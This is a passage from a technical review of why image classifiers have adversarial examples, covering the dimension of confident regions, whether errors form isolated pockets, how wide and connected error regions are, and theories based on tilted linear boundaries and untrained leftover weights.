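| Network | Values per image | Participation ratio: confident region | Participation ratio: natural images | Nearest neighbours: confident region | Nearest neighbours: natural images |
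|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, full-size images of scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not estimated | not estimated |

Images sampled from these regions look like noise to people. Since volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently assign to a class exponentially many images that people would not put there. They call this "exponential misalignment".

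CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so they used a similarity score between image and caption and required at least 0.6. Natural images score only about 0.3 against vague captions such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. The sampled region therefore excludes typical photographs of the thing described. The region for a caption of random letters had about the same dimension as those for meaningful captions, which suggests that the high dimension has little to do with what CLIP has learned about bedrooms or cats.

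### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues propose that a confident region with so many dimensions fills most of the input space, which leaves every image close to the region of every class. They illustrate this with a simple model, in which the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre. The expected squared L2 distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

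(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 6 comes from the variance of a uniform value between 0 and 1, which is 1/12. The difference between two such values has a variance of 1/6, so two random images are D/6 apart in squared distance, or 512 for CIFAR-10. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width, and the second covers the gap that remains in the others.

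They drew the radii from between 6 and 30, so that the full-dimensional ellipsoid would have roughly the volume they estimated for the standard network's region. As d rose to 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50. (The formula gives about 11 for these radii, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.)

The size of the region matters as much as its dimension. A full-dimensional ball with a radius of 1 would still be at a squared distance of about 468, hardly closer than a 20-dimensional ellipsoid. The participation ratio doesn't reflect size, because shrinking a cloud of points evenly leaves the ratio unchanged. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that dimension alone doesn't determine distance.

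Even a squared distance of 50 is much larger than a typical adversarial change, since the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per value allows a squared distance of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. So the model explains how a region could be much closer than a random point, but not why the change needed to reach it is too small to see.

### Eighteen networks

If the proposal is right, more robust networks should have confident regions that have fewer dimensions and are further away. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust accuracy, and both predictions held. The participation ratio fell to about 250 in the most robust networks, and the nearest-neighbour estimate fell to about 150. The squared distance from random noise to the region rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional regions to about 600 for the lowest. They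 found the same trends in a smaller group of ImageNet networks.

Some of the lowest-dimensional regions also produced recognisable pictures. In a network with 71.07 per cent robust accuracy, samples for horse, dog and deer looked like those animals, and their regions had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. But it seems a network can be fairly robust without low-dimensional regions. Another network, with 43.21 per cent robust accuracy, had ratios between 1,397 for dogs and 3,016 for frogs, and its samples looked like noise.

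The comparison shows only a correlation. The networks also differ in how they were trained and how much data they had, since robust training needs more, and none was trained specifically to reduce the dimension of its regions. Using one threshold for all the networks also complicates the comparison. Robust networks usually give only 60 to 70 per cent probability to the test images they label correctly, while standard ones often give 95 per cent or more. A threshold of 90 per cent is therefore unusually high for a robust network, but a standard network often reaches it on ordinary photographs.

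### Does starting from noise inflate the estimates?

A million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,072/(1 + 3,072/1,000,000), or 3,063, and the standard network's region came out at about 3,060. One possible explanation is that the search hardly has to change a noise image to make the network confident, so the sample is still essentially the noise it started from. That would also fit the variances in the standard networks' samples, which cluster around 0.1, close to the 1/12 of uniform noise, and the samples' flat frequency spectrum, which matches that of white noise.

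The same reasoning suggests that the measured dimension depends heavily on where the search starts. If it started from photographs of dogs and changed each one only slightly until the network called it a cat, the results would still be spread out much like dog photographs, with a participation ratio near 10. The same confident region for "cat" would then seem to have about 10 dimensions instead of 3,060.

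The high estimate is still meaningful. Starting from noise is a reasonable way to measure how much of the whole input space a region reaches, and in a standard network the region comes close to almost any random point. However, adversarial examples depend on how close the region comes to photographs.

Salvatore and colleagues repeated the sampling from natural images for the "truck" class. Across networks, the distances from natural images closely tracked those from noise and were consistently slightly shorter. This is good evidence that noise can stand in for natural images when measuring distance. They didn't repeat the dimension estimates with natural images. When they increased the sample size on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio levelled off by a million images. The nearest-neighbour estimate kept rising, but the order of the networks stayed the same.

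The estimate can be low even when the search starts from noise, since the same procedure gave about 250 for the most robust networks. But the search also had to travel furthest for those networks, which gave it the most opportunity to change the distribution of the original noise. If the images barely move, the distance is small and the participation ratio stays near 3,063. The link between high dimension and short distance is therefore partly built into the method, and the 18 networks provide less independent support for it than they seem to.

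An earlier method, from *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), avoids the noise. It starts from a training image of another class, picks d random directions, and searches only along combinations of those directions for an image that the network confidently assigns to the target class. In three dimensions, an infinite line and an infinite plane almost always meet, but two lines usually miss. In D dimensions, flat spaces generally meet when their dimensions add up to at least D. So if the search starts to succeed reliably at d directions, the region of images confidently assigned to the class behaves as if it had about D − d dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 network with over 90 per cent accuracy, fewer than 72 random directions were enough for every class, which puts every region above 3,000 dimensions, out of 3,072. Choosing the starting images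 from other distributions made no difference.

So the high dimension doesn't depend on starting from noise. But this method doesn't limit how far the search can travel, so it doesn't show that the regions are close to the photographs. Fort and colleagues also found the opposite relationship with performance. Networks that were more accurate and coped better with corrupted images had higher-dimensional regions. The two results may be compatible, because coping with blur or random noise isn't the same as resisting a search for the smallest change. But they mean that a lower dimension isn't a general sign of a better classifier.

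*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) took measurements around natural CIFAR-10 images instead. Adding adversarial dimensions around an image required longer perturbations, but their length grew less than proportionally to the number of dimensions. For the ordinarily trained network, the number of adversarial dimensions also increased much faster with distance from the image.

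## Are the errors isolated points scattered around every image?

Some of the networks in the 2013 experiments labelled over 98 per cent of new digits correctly, yet the search always found an error close to any image it started from. Szegedy and colleagues thought these two facts seemed contradictory. They suggested that errors might be so improbable that they almost never appear in a test set, yet so dense, like the rational numbers, that one lies near virtually every test image. They described the errors as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit.

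### The rational-number analogy

Rational numbers are ratios of whole numbers, such as 3/4. There are infinitely many between any two real numbers, but a real number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1. Tanay and Griffin used this fact to describe a classifier meant to separate positive numbers from negative ones. It labels every number correctly except the rational ones. A random test set will contain only irrational numbers, so the classifier gets a perfect score.

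The classifier correctly labels √2, or 1.41421356…, as "+". It labels 1.414 as "−" because that number is rational, and 1.414 is about 0.0002 away from √2. It also labels 1.4142136 as "−", and that number is about 0.00000004 away. More decimal places give closer errors, so there is no closest one, and a minimal-perturbation search would have no answer.

A network can't behave exactly like this because its scores vary continuously with the pixels, so every correctly labelled image has an error-free region around it. But we can loosen the analogy by supposing that the errors on the number line fill intervals a billionth wide, one at every thousandth. They take up a millionth of the line, so a test set of 10,000 random numbers has only about a 1 per cent chance of containing an error, even though every number is within 0.0005 of one.

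Statisticians discussed the idea at a reading group in 2014, and *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* records part of the discussion. Martin Azizyan pointed out that a classifier could always be wrong on a dense subset without affecting its risk (average error). The presenter agreed, but seemed to doubt that anyone could prove "a countable dense subset of adversarial dogs" exists.

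### What the 2013 experiments measured

The best-known examples in the 2013 paper came from AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet photographs. Over 64 images, the average distortion, measured as the root mean square change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0065. This is less than two steps out of 256 levels. Szegedy and colleagues chose the published examples at random, and AlexNet labelled every altered picture "ostrich".

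More detailed measurements come from MNIST. Two small networks had test errors of 1.64 and 1.54 per cent and made no errors on their training images. Distortions averaging 0.058 and 0.065, or about 1.6 and 1.8 in L2 norm, were enough to reduce their accuracy on those training images to zero. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes a larger change, but it caused no errors on the training images in either network. On new images, it raised the error of three similar networks from 2 or 2.1 per cent to between 2.6 and 2.8 per cent. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51 per cent of them right.

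Szegedy and colleagues also tested each network on images they had altered to fool another. Images altered for the smaller of the two networks fooled the larger one 6.6 per cent of the time, and images altered for the larger one fooled the smaller one 20.3 per cent of the time. Some of the other transfer figures are weaker evidence than they appear. For example, a heavily constrained linear classifier mislabelled 21.1 per cent of the images altered for the smaller network, but it also mislabelled 21.2 per cent of the unaltered images.

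To find out whether the errors depended on the particular training images, they split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000. Networks A and B had different designs and learned from the same half. Network C had the same design as A and learned from the other half. The researchers altered test images to fool each network, then lengthened every change to a distortion of 0.1:

| Test images | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
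|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest changes that fool A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Smallest changes that fool B | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Smallest changes that fool C | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Changes for A, lengthened | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Changes for B, lengthened | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Changes for C, lengthened | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes barely transferred between the halves, but the lengthened ones caused errors in 22 to 50 per cent of cases. The lengthened changes went about two-thirds further than the smallest ones, and each network still mislabelled every image altered for it. If the error regions found by the search had been narrow pockets, many of the longer changes should have come out on the far side.

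The linear classifiers in the same experiments are even clearer evidence against the pocket account. Because their scores are weighted sums of the pixels, the scores of a blend of two images are the same blend of the two images' scores. If both images get the label "7", every blend of them does too. Each label's region is therefore a single convex piece, so there can't be any pockets. Yet one linear classifier fell to zero accuracy at an average distortion of 0.062, about the same as the two networks. It was less accurate than they were to begin with, at 7.4 per cent test error, and Tanay and Griffin argue that linear classifiers on MNIST make a different, more visible kind of error than deep networks on ImageNet. But the result shows that errors can be this close to digits without pockets.

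### Could training create pockets?

Tanay and Griffin asked why a network would learn anything as strange as the number-line classifier. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested only that the strong nonlinearity of deep networks made pockets possible.

*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) later proposed that wrong labels in the training data could cause such errors. Suppose a training image of a 3 is mislabelled "8". A network that fits every training label exactly will be wrong about that image and others very close to it. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, a growing training set will eventually contain mislabelled images close to every point in the data. The paper proves that the errors can become dense in this way while their total probability shrinks to zero, as the rational-number analogy requires. *Fit without fear* (2021) compares the mislabelled spots to raisins in bread, but also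 calls it plausible that several effects combine to produce adversarial examples. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves a related result for finite training sets. With enough noisy examples, a large portion of the data has a mislabelled training point nearby, so any classifier that fits them all has errors near that portion.

In the standard image collections, mislabelled training images don't seem to be close enough to the test images to create small pockets of error near them. Yang and colleagues found that every test image in CIFAR-10 and MNIST was at least several times the usual perturbation away from any training image with a different label. If a training 3 labelled "8" had been within the usual perturbation of a correctly labelled test 3, the smallest distance they measured for MNIST would have been much shorter. A mislabelled image further away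 could still affect the test image, but only if it caused errors across a broad region rather than in a small pocket.

### How wide are the error regions?

Two of the researchers behind the 2013 paper soon rejected the rational-number picture. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved an image of a 4 along a straight line in input space and recorded the network's ten scores on the way. The wrong labels were stable over long stretches of the line, so they concluded that errors lie in "contiguous regions" along it, "not in fine pockets". This experiment covers only one image, but they also changed every pixel of each MNIST test image by 0.25, up or down according to the slope of the loss. This single step, the same size for every image, fooled the same kind of network 89.4 per cent of the time. A fixed step would be unlikely to work so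 often if errors occurred only at very precise distances.

A line shows how far a region extends in only one direction. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested many directions by adding random noise to adversarial images. They used 125 such images for each of three classifiers, with 100 samples of noise at each strength. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the change that made the images adversarial before all of them lost their wrong labels. If an image had been in a round pocket smaller than that change, much weaker noise would have pushed it out.

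The wrong labels were still much less stable than the correct labels of the original images. An image could also survive strong random noise without being deep inside a region, if it were slightly past a wide, nearly flat boundary. This is because in n dimensions, noise of a given length typically moves an image only about 1/√n of that length in any particular direction, or about 1/383 for the ImageNet network in this experiment, which used 146,523 values per image.

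Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the width of the error region by counting how many mutually perpendicular changes all cause an error. Suppose the boundary is flat and the shortest route to it is 1 unit long. A step of 5 units reaches the boundary if at least α = 1/5 of its length lies along the shortest route. For k perpendicular steps, the squares of these fractions add up to at most 1, so kα² ≤ 1 and k is at most 25. In general, the maximum is 1/α², rounded down, or the number of pixel values if that is smaller.

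In tests on MNIST, changes of length 5 fooled a fully connected network in an average of 44.28 independent directions per image, and in more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. An average of 24.87 of the directions also fooled a second network. Among random changes of the same length within the space that these directions span, 99 per cent fooled the first network. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, was fooled in an average of 15.18 directions, of which 2.24 also fooled a second network, and 80 per cent of the random changes worked.

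The count of 25 dimensions depends heavily on the length of the change. The length used, 5, is about three times the average minimum in the 2013 experiments, and at the minimum length only one direction reaches a flat boundary. So 25 isn't a fixed property of the error region, but the success of the random changes is hard to explain if the errors are scattered pockets. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) models errors with similar geometry. It assumes that a line in an adversarial direction crosses the boundary only once near the image, so the errors at a given distance form a cap around that direction, like the ice around a pole.

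### Are the errors cut off from the rest of their class?

An error region could be wide and still be separate from the real members of the class. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) took images that the network CaffeNet gave the same label and looked for paths between them that stay inside that label's region. Their algorithm first tries a straight line. If the line leaves the region, the algorithm moves the line's midpoint back inside with the smallest change it can find, then repeats this on each half.

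They tried 1,000 pairs of real images, 1,000 pairs of a real image and an adversarial one, and 1,000 pairs of a real image and random static altered to get the same label. The algorithm found a nearly straight path every time. So a picture of something else that the network mistakes for a puma seems to be in the same region as the real pumas. The regions aren't convex, though. A random blend of two real images with the same label kept that label about 80 per cent of the time, while blends of five or more usually lost it.

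Fawzi and colleagues also measured the curvature of two other networks' boundaries at the closest point to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The boundaries were almost flat in the large majority of directions, whereas the surface of a small round pocket would curve strongly in all of them.

The path result has a weakness, because the algorithm repairs its path with the same kind of small change that creates adversarial examples. If every label's region passes close to almost every image, a repair is nearly always available, and the path may run through narrow parts of the region. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) found some evidence that real and adversarial images are connected differently. They drew straight lines between 5,000 pairs of real ImageNet images and between 5,000 pairs of a real image and an adversarial one. The highest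 loss along the line averaged 2.27 for real pairs, which corresponds to a probability of about 10 per cent for the shared label. For pairs with an adversarial image it averaged 5.82, or about 0.3 per cent. They could still find a low-loss path to an adversarial image, but it took repeated repairs.

Connectedness may also have little to do with what a network learns. Vrabel and colleagues conjecture that inputs with the same prediction are connected even in untrained networks, simply because the input space has so many dimensions. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) discusses a theorem that every decision region is connected, whatever the training data, if no layer is wider than the input and the weights and activation function meet certain conditions.

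A connected region can still have holes. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) took closed loops of images with the same label and tried to fill each loop with a surface of images with that label. They succeeded for all 6,000 loops, 1,000 in each of six ImageNet networks, at a resolution of about half a grey level per pixel. In an artificial region with a known hole, the method correctly failed to fill a loop around the hole unless the hole was smaller than this resolution. When they checked two of the surfaces from real networks more densely, 6 of 8,450 points had a different label.

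This is good evidence that the regions have no large tunnels through them, but we can't infer much from it about small pockets of another label. In three or more dimensions, a surface filling the loop can bend around such a pocket, so the loop can still be filled. The corners of the loops were also ordinary validation images, not adversarial ones. The search by Fawzi and colleagues is more relevant here because it starts at the error and finds a path to real images of the class it was assigned.

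### A count of the regions around an image

*Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) makes the best case for a finely divided input space. Fort found single changes that, when added to each of about 160 images, gave each image its own label, chosen in advance. To estimate how many regions this requires, suppose N regions surround each image and each region has one of C labels at random. The chance that a given change produces the right label for all n images is (1/C)^n, so a suitable change should exist only if N is at least C^n. With 1,000 labels and 100 images, C^n is 10^300. Fort gives the estimate only roughly, as 10 to a power of order 100.

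However, a single change can give many images their chosen labels even if each image has very few regions around it. Suppose there are just two labels and one flat boundary near each image, which makes two regions. Choosing a label for each of 160 images then puts 160 linear conditions on the change, which has 150,528 pixel values to adjust. If the boundaries face in independent directions, some change satisfies all the conditions, though it may have to be large. Fort's formula would still imply 2^160 regions, or about 10^48, around each image. The changes in the experiments were also large by the usual standard of 8/255, and Fort didn't test whether the regions connect elsewhere.

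Other results in the same paper are harder to explain with one flat boundary. Fort found a straight line from a photograph of an aeroplane along which the label changed to five chosen classes in turn. Each label also held for some distance between the points Fort had optimised. In another case, a picture of a bird kept the label "nematode" when the original change was multiplied by anything from 1 to about 160. A line can evidently cross many regions, but the regions have substantial width. Networks trained on random labels were easier to attack in this way, which fits the idea that fitting wrong labels makes the regions more intricate.

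### Low probability without pockets

The claims that errors are improbable and that they lie close to nearly every image have both held up. The evidence is mostly against the claim that errors occupy small, scattered regions, but the other two claims don't depend on it. An error region can fill much of the input space and still have low probability if natural images rarely fall inside it. Goodfellow and colleagues even claimed that most of the space consists of adversarial and meaningless images, with correct labels only on a thin set around the data.

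A classifier can have a perfect test score and an error close to every data point without any pockets. Suppose the data from the number-line example lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, and the true label depends only on whether a point is left or right of zero. A classifier that is right about every point below a height of 0.001 and wrong about every point above it gets a perfect test score. Every data point is 0.001 away from an error, but the errors fill the whole plane above that height. The boundary Tanay and Griffin proposed as an alternative to pockets is similar, because it stays close to the images as it extends beyond the data manifold.

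## How can a decision boundary run close to the data without costing accuracy?

A straight line in a plane can already do this. Suppose each image is a point (x, y) and the two classes lie at x = −1 and x = +1. Within each class, x doesn't vary at all, and y follows a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.001, so the data form two tiny vertical dashes. The obvious boundary is the vertical line x = 0, which is 1 unit from both classes. If we rotate this line about the origin by an angle θ, its equation becomes x cos θ + y sin θ = 0, and its distance from the centre of each class shrinks to cos θ. For the centre of the right-hand class, (1, 0), the numbers are:

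| Tilt | Distance to the boundary | Closest point on the boundary | Distance of that point from the data in y | Share of data mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.71 | (0.5, −0.5) | 500 standard deviations | practically 0 |
| 80° | 0.17 | (0.97, −0.17) | 171 standard deviations | practically 0 |
| 89° | 0.017 | (0.9997, −0.017) | 17 standard deviations | practically 0 |
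| 89.9° | 0.0017 | (1.0000, −0.0017) | 1.7 standard deviations | 4 per cent |

At 89 degrees, the smallest change that flips the classifier's label is only 0.017 units. In a normal distribution, about one point in 10^68 lies that far out on that side, so no training or test set will contain one. The change leaves x almost the same, so if x determines the true label, the classifier is wrong about the point just past the boundary. It is still right about practically every point it will receive, because such points are so rare.

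The last row shows that the boundary can approach the data with little loss of accuracy only until it is a few standard deviations away. Tanay and Griffin similarly argue that for any accurate linear classifier, the mean image of a class normally has to be more than one standard deviation from the boundary, measured perpendicular to it. Such a classifier can therefore have very close adversarial examples only if the data vary very little in some direction.

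### Reflecting images through the boundary

To extend this to any number of pixels, Tanay and Griffin write the score of an image x as d(x) = c·x + c₀, where the weight vector c has length 1. The score is then the distance from the boundary, with a sign for the side. They define the mirror image of x as

m(x) = x − 2d(x)c

The image x − 2d(x)c is the closest one with the opposite score, so the classifier assigns it to the other class as strongly as it assigns x to its original class. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is half as large and gives x − d(x)c.

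If that halfway image lies between the classes, going the same distance again should produce a member of the other class. So for two classes I and J, they say a boundary has no adversarial examples exactly when m(I) = J and m(J) = I. This is stricter than Freiesleben's definition, because a mirror image that belongs to neither class counts as adversarial even if it has no true label and so cannot be misclassified.

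One experiment used two artificial classes of 100 by 100 pixel images. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in class I and white in class J. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly, including new ones. It gave the noisy pixels weights near zero and all the pixels in the right half about the same weight. The smallest change that flips an image from class I therefore turns its black half grey, which people would also place between the classes. Reflecting the image across the boundary gives a real member of J. Since 5,000 pixels each have to change from 0 to 0.5, the flip is an L2 distance of about 35 away.

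This example shows that linearity and many dimensions are not enough to cause adversarial examples. The images have 10,000 dimensions, and the 5,000 pixels in the right half are always either all black or all white, so there are thousands of directions in which the images never vary. The boundary doesn't lean towards any of them.

### Adversarial strength as an angle

Most boundaries fail the mirror condition to some degree, so Tanay and Griffin also define a measure of strength. Let i and j be the mean images of the two classes. The adversarial strength for class I is

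s = arctan( ‖j − m(i)‖ / ‖i − m(i)‖ )

The strength is zero if reflecting i gives j, and approaches 90 degrees if the mirror image is hardly different from i itself.

The baseline for comparison is the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives an image the label of the closer class mean. Its boundary crosses the line between the class means i and j at the midpoint and at a right angle, so reflecting i across the boundary gives exactly j, and the classifier has zero strength. The deviation angle δ of any other classifier is the angle between its weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier.

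If the other boundary also passes through the midpoint, the strength equals δ. Reflection through a plane that contains the midpoint doesn't change an image's distance from the midpoint. The images i, j and m(i) therefore lie on a circle with the line from i to j as its diameter, and by Thales's theorem the triangle they form has a right angle at m(i). The angle at i is δ. If the means are 2R apart, the side from i to m(i) is 2R cos δ long and the side from m(i) to j is 2R sin δ long. Their ratio is tan δ, so s = δ. (When the boundary misses the midpoint, one class has stronger adversarial examples than the other.)

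In the plane example, the boundary at 89 degrees has a strength of 89 degrees. It reflects (1, 0) to about (0.9994, −0.035), whereas a member of the other class would be near (−1, 0).

### How many labels change?

Tanay and Griffin then calculated how tilting the boundary affects the labels it gives the data. Suppose the data have variance v₁ in the direction in which the untilted boundary separates them, and a much smaller variance v₂ in the direction of the tilt. If v₂ is zero, tilting from an angle θ₁ to an angle θ₂ multiplies every score by cos θ₂ / cos θ₁. This factor is positive when both angles are below 90 degrees, so no label changes.

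If v₂ isn't zero and the data follow a normal distribution centred on the boundary, the share of labels that change is

(1/π) [ arctan(√(v₂/v₁) tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v₂/v₁) tan θ₁) ]

The formula comes from stretching the thin direction until the cloud of data is round. When two lines cross at the centre of a round cloud at an angle φ, a share φ/π of the points lies between them. Stretching also multiplies the tangent of each line's tilt by √(v₂/v₁).

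When the variance ratio is 10^−6, increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees (10 to 90 per cent of a right angle) changes the labels of only 0.2 per cent of points, or (0.00631 − 0.00016)/π. The same tilt reduces cos θ from 0.99 to 0.16, which brings a typical point about six times closer to the boundary. A single normal cloud is a hard test because many of its points start right beside the boundary. In the plane example none do, and the same tilt changes no labels in practice.

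So we can't tell from accuracy on real images which of these boundaries a classifier has. But the calculation shows only that a strongly tilted boundary is possible, and we still need to explain why training would produce one.

### When a tilt is worth having

Some tilts improve accuracy. The nearest-centroid classifier has no adversarial strength, but it is rarely the most accurate linear classifier, and a better one usually has to lean away from it. Tanay and Griffin use this to divide adversarial examples into three types:

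- Type 0 affects the nearest-centroid classifier itself. It arises because real classes are not exact mirror images of each other.
- Type 1 affects classifiers that deviate from the nearest-centroid classifier by no more than the most accurate linear classifier does. Up to that angle, tilting can reduce the error rate.
- Type 2 affects classifiers that deviate further. Some other linear classifier is at least as accurate and has weaker adversarial examples.

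They set no upper limit on the deviation of the most accurate classifier, so type 1 examples could also be very strong on some problems.

The experiments used support vector machines, which are linear classifiers that place the boundary to leave the widest possible margin between the classes. A hard-margin machine must put every training image on the correct side. A soft-margin machine can put some on the wrong side, but each one adds a penalty scaled by a parameter C. A low C regularises the classifier strongly, which means it keeps the classifier from fitting its training examples too closely.

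In the first experiment, 5 per cent of the half-noise images were replaced with pure noise but kept their labels. A classifier can only guess the labels of the pure-noise images, so the lowest possible error rate is 2.5 per cent. The soft-margin machine deviated by 3 per cent of a right angle. The hard-margin machine fitted every training label, including the meaningless ones, and deviated by 97 per cent of a right angle. If its boundary passes through the midpoint between the mean images, this tilt brings them about 20 times closer to it. Although the classifier was linear, the changes that flipped its labels were barely visible and looked like fine static, as they do for deep networks.

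The second experiment separated the 3s from the 7s in MNIST, with C ranging from 10^−5 to 10. With the strongest regularisation (C = 10^−5), the deviation was about 5 per cent of a right angle. It rose almost linearly with the logarithm of C, reaching 92 per cent. Test error was lowest at C = 10^−2. At higher values of C, training error approached zero while test error rose, the usual sign of overfitting.

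Tanay and Griffin also found that at moderate values of C, the part of the weight vector that deviated from the nearest-centroid direction lay mostly in high-variance directions, and that at the highest values it moved into low-variance ones. It never had a component in directions in which the training digits don't vary at all, because such a component doesn't help to fit any training label.

### Is overfitting the cause?

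Tanay and Griffin suggest that the adversarial examples of deep networks are also type 2, and that better regularisation might remove them. They didn't test this on a deep network, and one of their results shows that a boundary can tilt strongly without the usual signs of overfitting.

They repeated the MNIST experiment after two standard kinds of preprocessing. Pixelwise normalisation rescales the pixels to a common spread, and whitening does the same for the principal directions of the data. Each time they used the best-performing value of C. Test error was 1.2 per cent with normalisation and 1.5 per cent with whitening, slightly better than without preprocessing. But measured in the original pixel space, the deviation was 95 per cent of a right angle with normalisation and almost exactly a right angle with whitening.

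With normalisation, changes to pixels near the edge of the image, which don't affect the digit, could flip the label. With whitening, a change of about 10^−18 was enough, far smaller than the step between two grey levels. Whitening is an extreme case, because numerical errors left traces of variance in directions that should have had none, and the preprocessing magnified them. Tanay and Griffin note that ignoring directions with very little variance would prevent this.

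Regularisation penalises large weights, and rescaling changes which weights count as large. If a pixel varies by only a thousandth as much as the others, rescaling multiplies its values by a thousand. A modest weight on the rescaled pixel is then equivalent to a weight a thousand times larger on the original. The classifier can therefore rely heavily on that pixel with little penalty, and may do so because the pixel helps it classify images correctly.

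This also makes the distinction between type 1 and type 2 harder to apply. Showing that these classifiers suffer from type 2 would require a less tilted classifier that is at least as accurate, and the ones trained on unprocessed pixels were slightly less accurate. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) proposes a related explanation. It defines on-manifold and off-manifold directions by how much the features vary, and links vulnerability to classes that the on-manifold directions don't separate. A classifier would then have to use the low-variance, off-manifold directions to be accurate.

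### Random weights that training never changes

A curved boundary can also run close to the data without affecting accuracy. Suppose the data lie on the line y = 0 and a network computes the score g(x) + By, with a positive score for one class and a negative score for the other. On the data the score is g(x), however complicated g is, so B has no effect on accuracy. The label flips at y = −g(x)/B, which is only 0.01 from the data if g(x) is 1 and B is 100. Theories of trained networks differ mainly in how they explain why B would be large.

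Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, trace the boundary's closeness to the data to the random weights a network starts with. If a corner pixel is black, with a value of 0, in every training image, its weights are always multiplied by zero, so they never affect the training loss and training never changes them. If somebody later brightens that pixel, those random weights will change the score.

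Their theory generalises this to data that lie exactly in a flat subspace of the input space. It covers networks with one hidden layer, where training changes only the first layer of weights. Each training step adds a combination of training images to a hidden unit's weights. These combinations all lie in the subspace, so the part of the weights perpendicular to it keeps its initial value.

Let d be the number of pixel values, ℓ the number of dimensions perpendicular to the data, m the number of hidden units and k the number that are active for a given image. With high probability, the slope of the score in the perpendicular directions is at least

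√( kℓ / (2md) )

If half the units are active and 90 per cent of the dimensions are perpendicular to the data, the slope is at least 0.47. Melamed and colleagues also prove that moving along a single perpendicular direction can flip the label of any image in the subspace. The change has length at most 8√2 |N(x)| (m/k′) √(d/ℓ), where N(x) is the network's score and k′ is the number of active units that push the score towards the other label.

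The second theorem gives little information about images of ordinary size. It requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), so a network for 784 pixels could have no more than three hidden units. The paper describes this as a limitation of the proof technique. The constants are also large. For a score of 1, with a quarter of the units counted in k′ and the same 90 per cent, the limit on the length of the flipping change is about 48, but no two MNIST images can be more than 28 apart. The theorem is more informative about how lengths grow with the number of pixels. An image's length grows with √d, whereas the length of the flipping change need not grow nearly as fast.

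The experiments are better evidence for the mechanism. Melamed and colleagues reduced MNIST to its 32 main directions and trained three-layer networks with smaller and smaller starting weights in the first layer. As those weights shrank, the boundary moved further from the images in searches perpendicular to the 32-dimensional subspace and in unrestricted searches, but its distance within the subspace hardly changed. This is what we would expect if the leftover random weights were keeping the boundary close.

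They also prove that regularisation reduces the problem, because it shrinks the leftover weights a little at every step. Training never used those weights to fit anything, so the vulnerability in their setting doesn't come from overfitting. Even if regularisation made deep networks more robust, then, that wouldn't show that overfitting had made them vulnerable.

Real images lie only roughly in a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues report that 90 per cent of the variance lies in 86 directions for MNIST and 98 for CIFAR-10. The rest lies in other directions, and training can act on it. Melamed and colleagues leave curved data manifolds as an open problem.

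### Training for longer

In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) object that the leftover weights matter only because training stops. If it continued forever, the other weights would keep growing and the leftover ones would become negligible in comparison. They accept that real training is always finite, but don't think this is the main cause.

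The theory models the data as clusters, each with d intrinsic dimensions in a space of D dimensions. Each cluster also has its own small random shift in all D dimensions. Every member of a cluster has the same shift, so the network can use it to predict the label, and training gives weight to directions outside the d intrinsic ones. The theory assumes one hidden layer, training to convergence, and clusters that are nearly at right angles to one another.

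They prove that such a network labels new data from the same clusters correctly with high probability, and that small off-manifold changes can still flip those labels. As the gap D − d grows, the L-infinity size of the change needed approaches zero. Its L2 size levels off above zero, and the corresponding limit for on-manifold changes is similar or slightly smaller. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the closest flip under L2 is off the manifold. Its conditions also seem to require thousands of intrinsic dimensions, far more than image collections are estimated to have.

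In simulations with 100 intrinsic dimensions, unrestricted L2 attacks moved increasingly off the manifold as D grew. Smaller starting weights and regularisation improved robustness only slightly, which suggests that leftover random weights weren't the main problem in these simulations.

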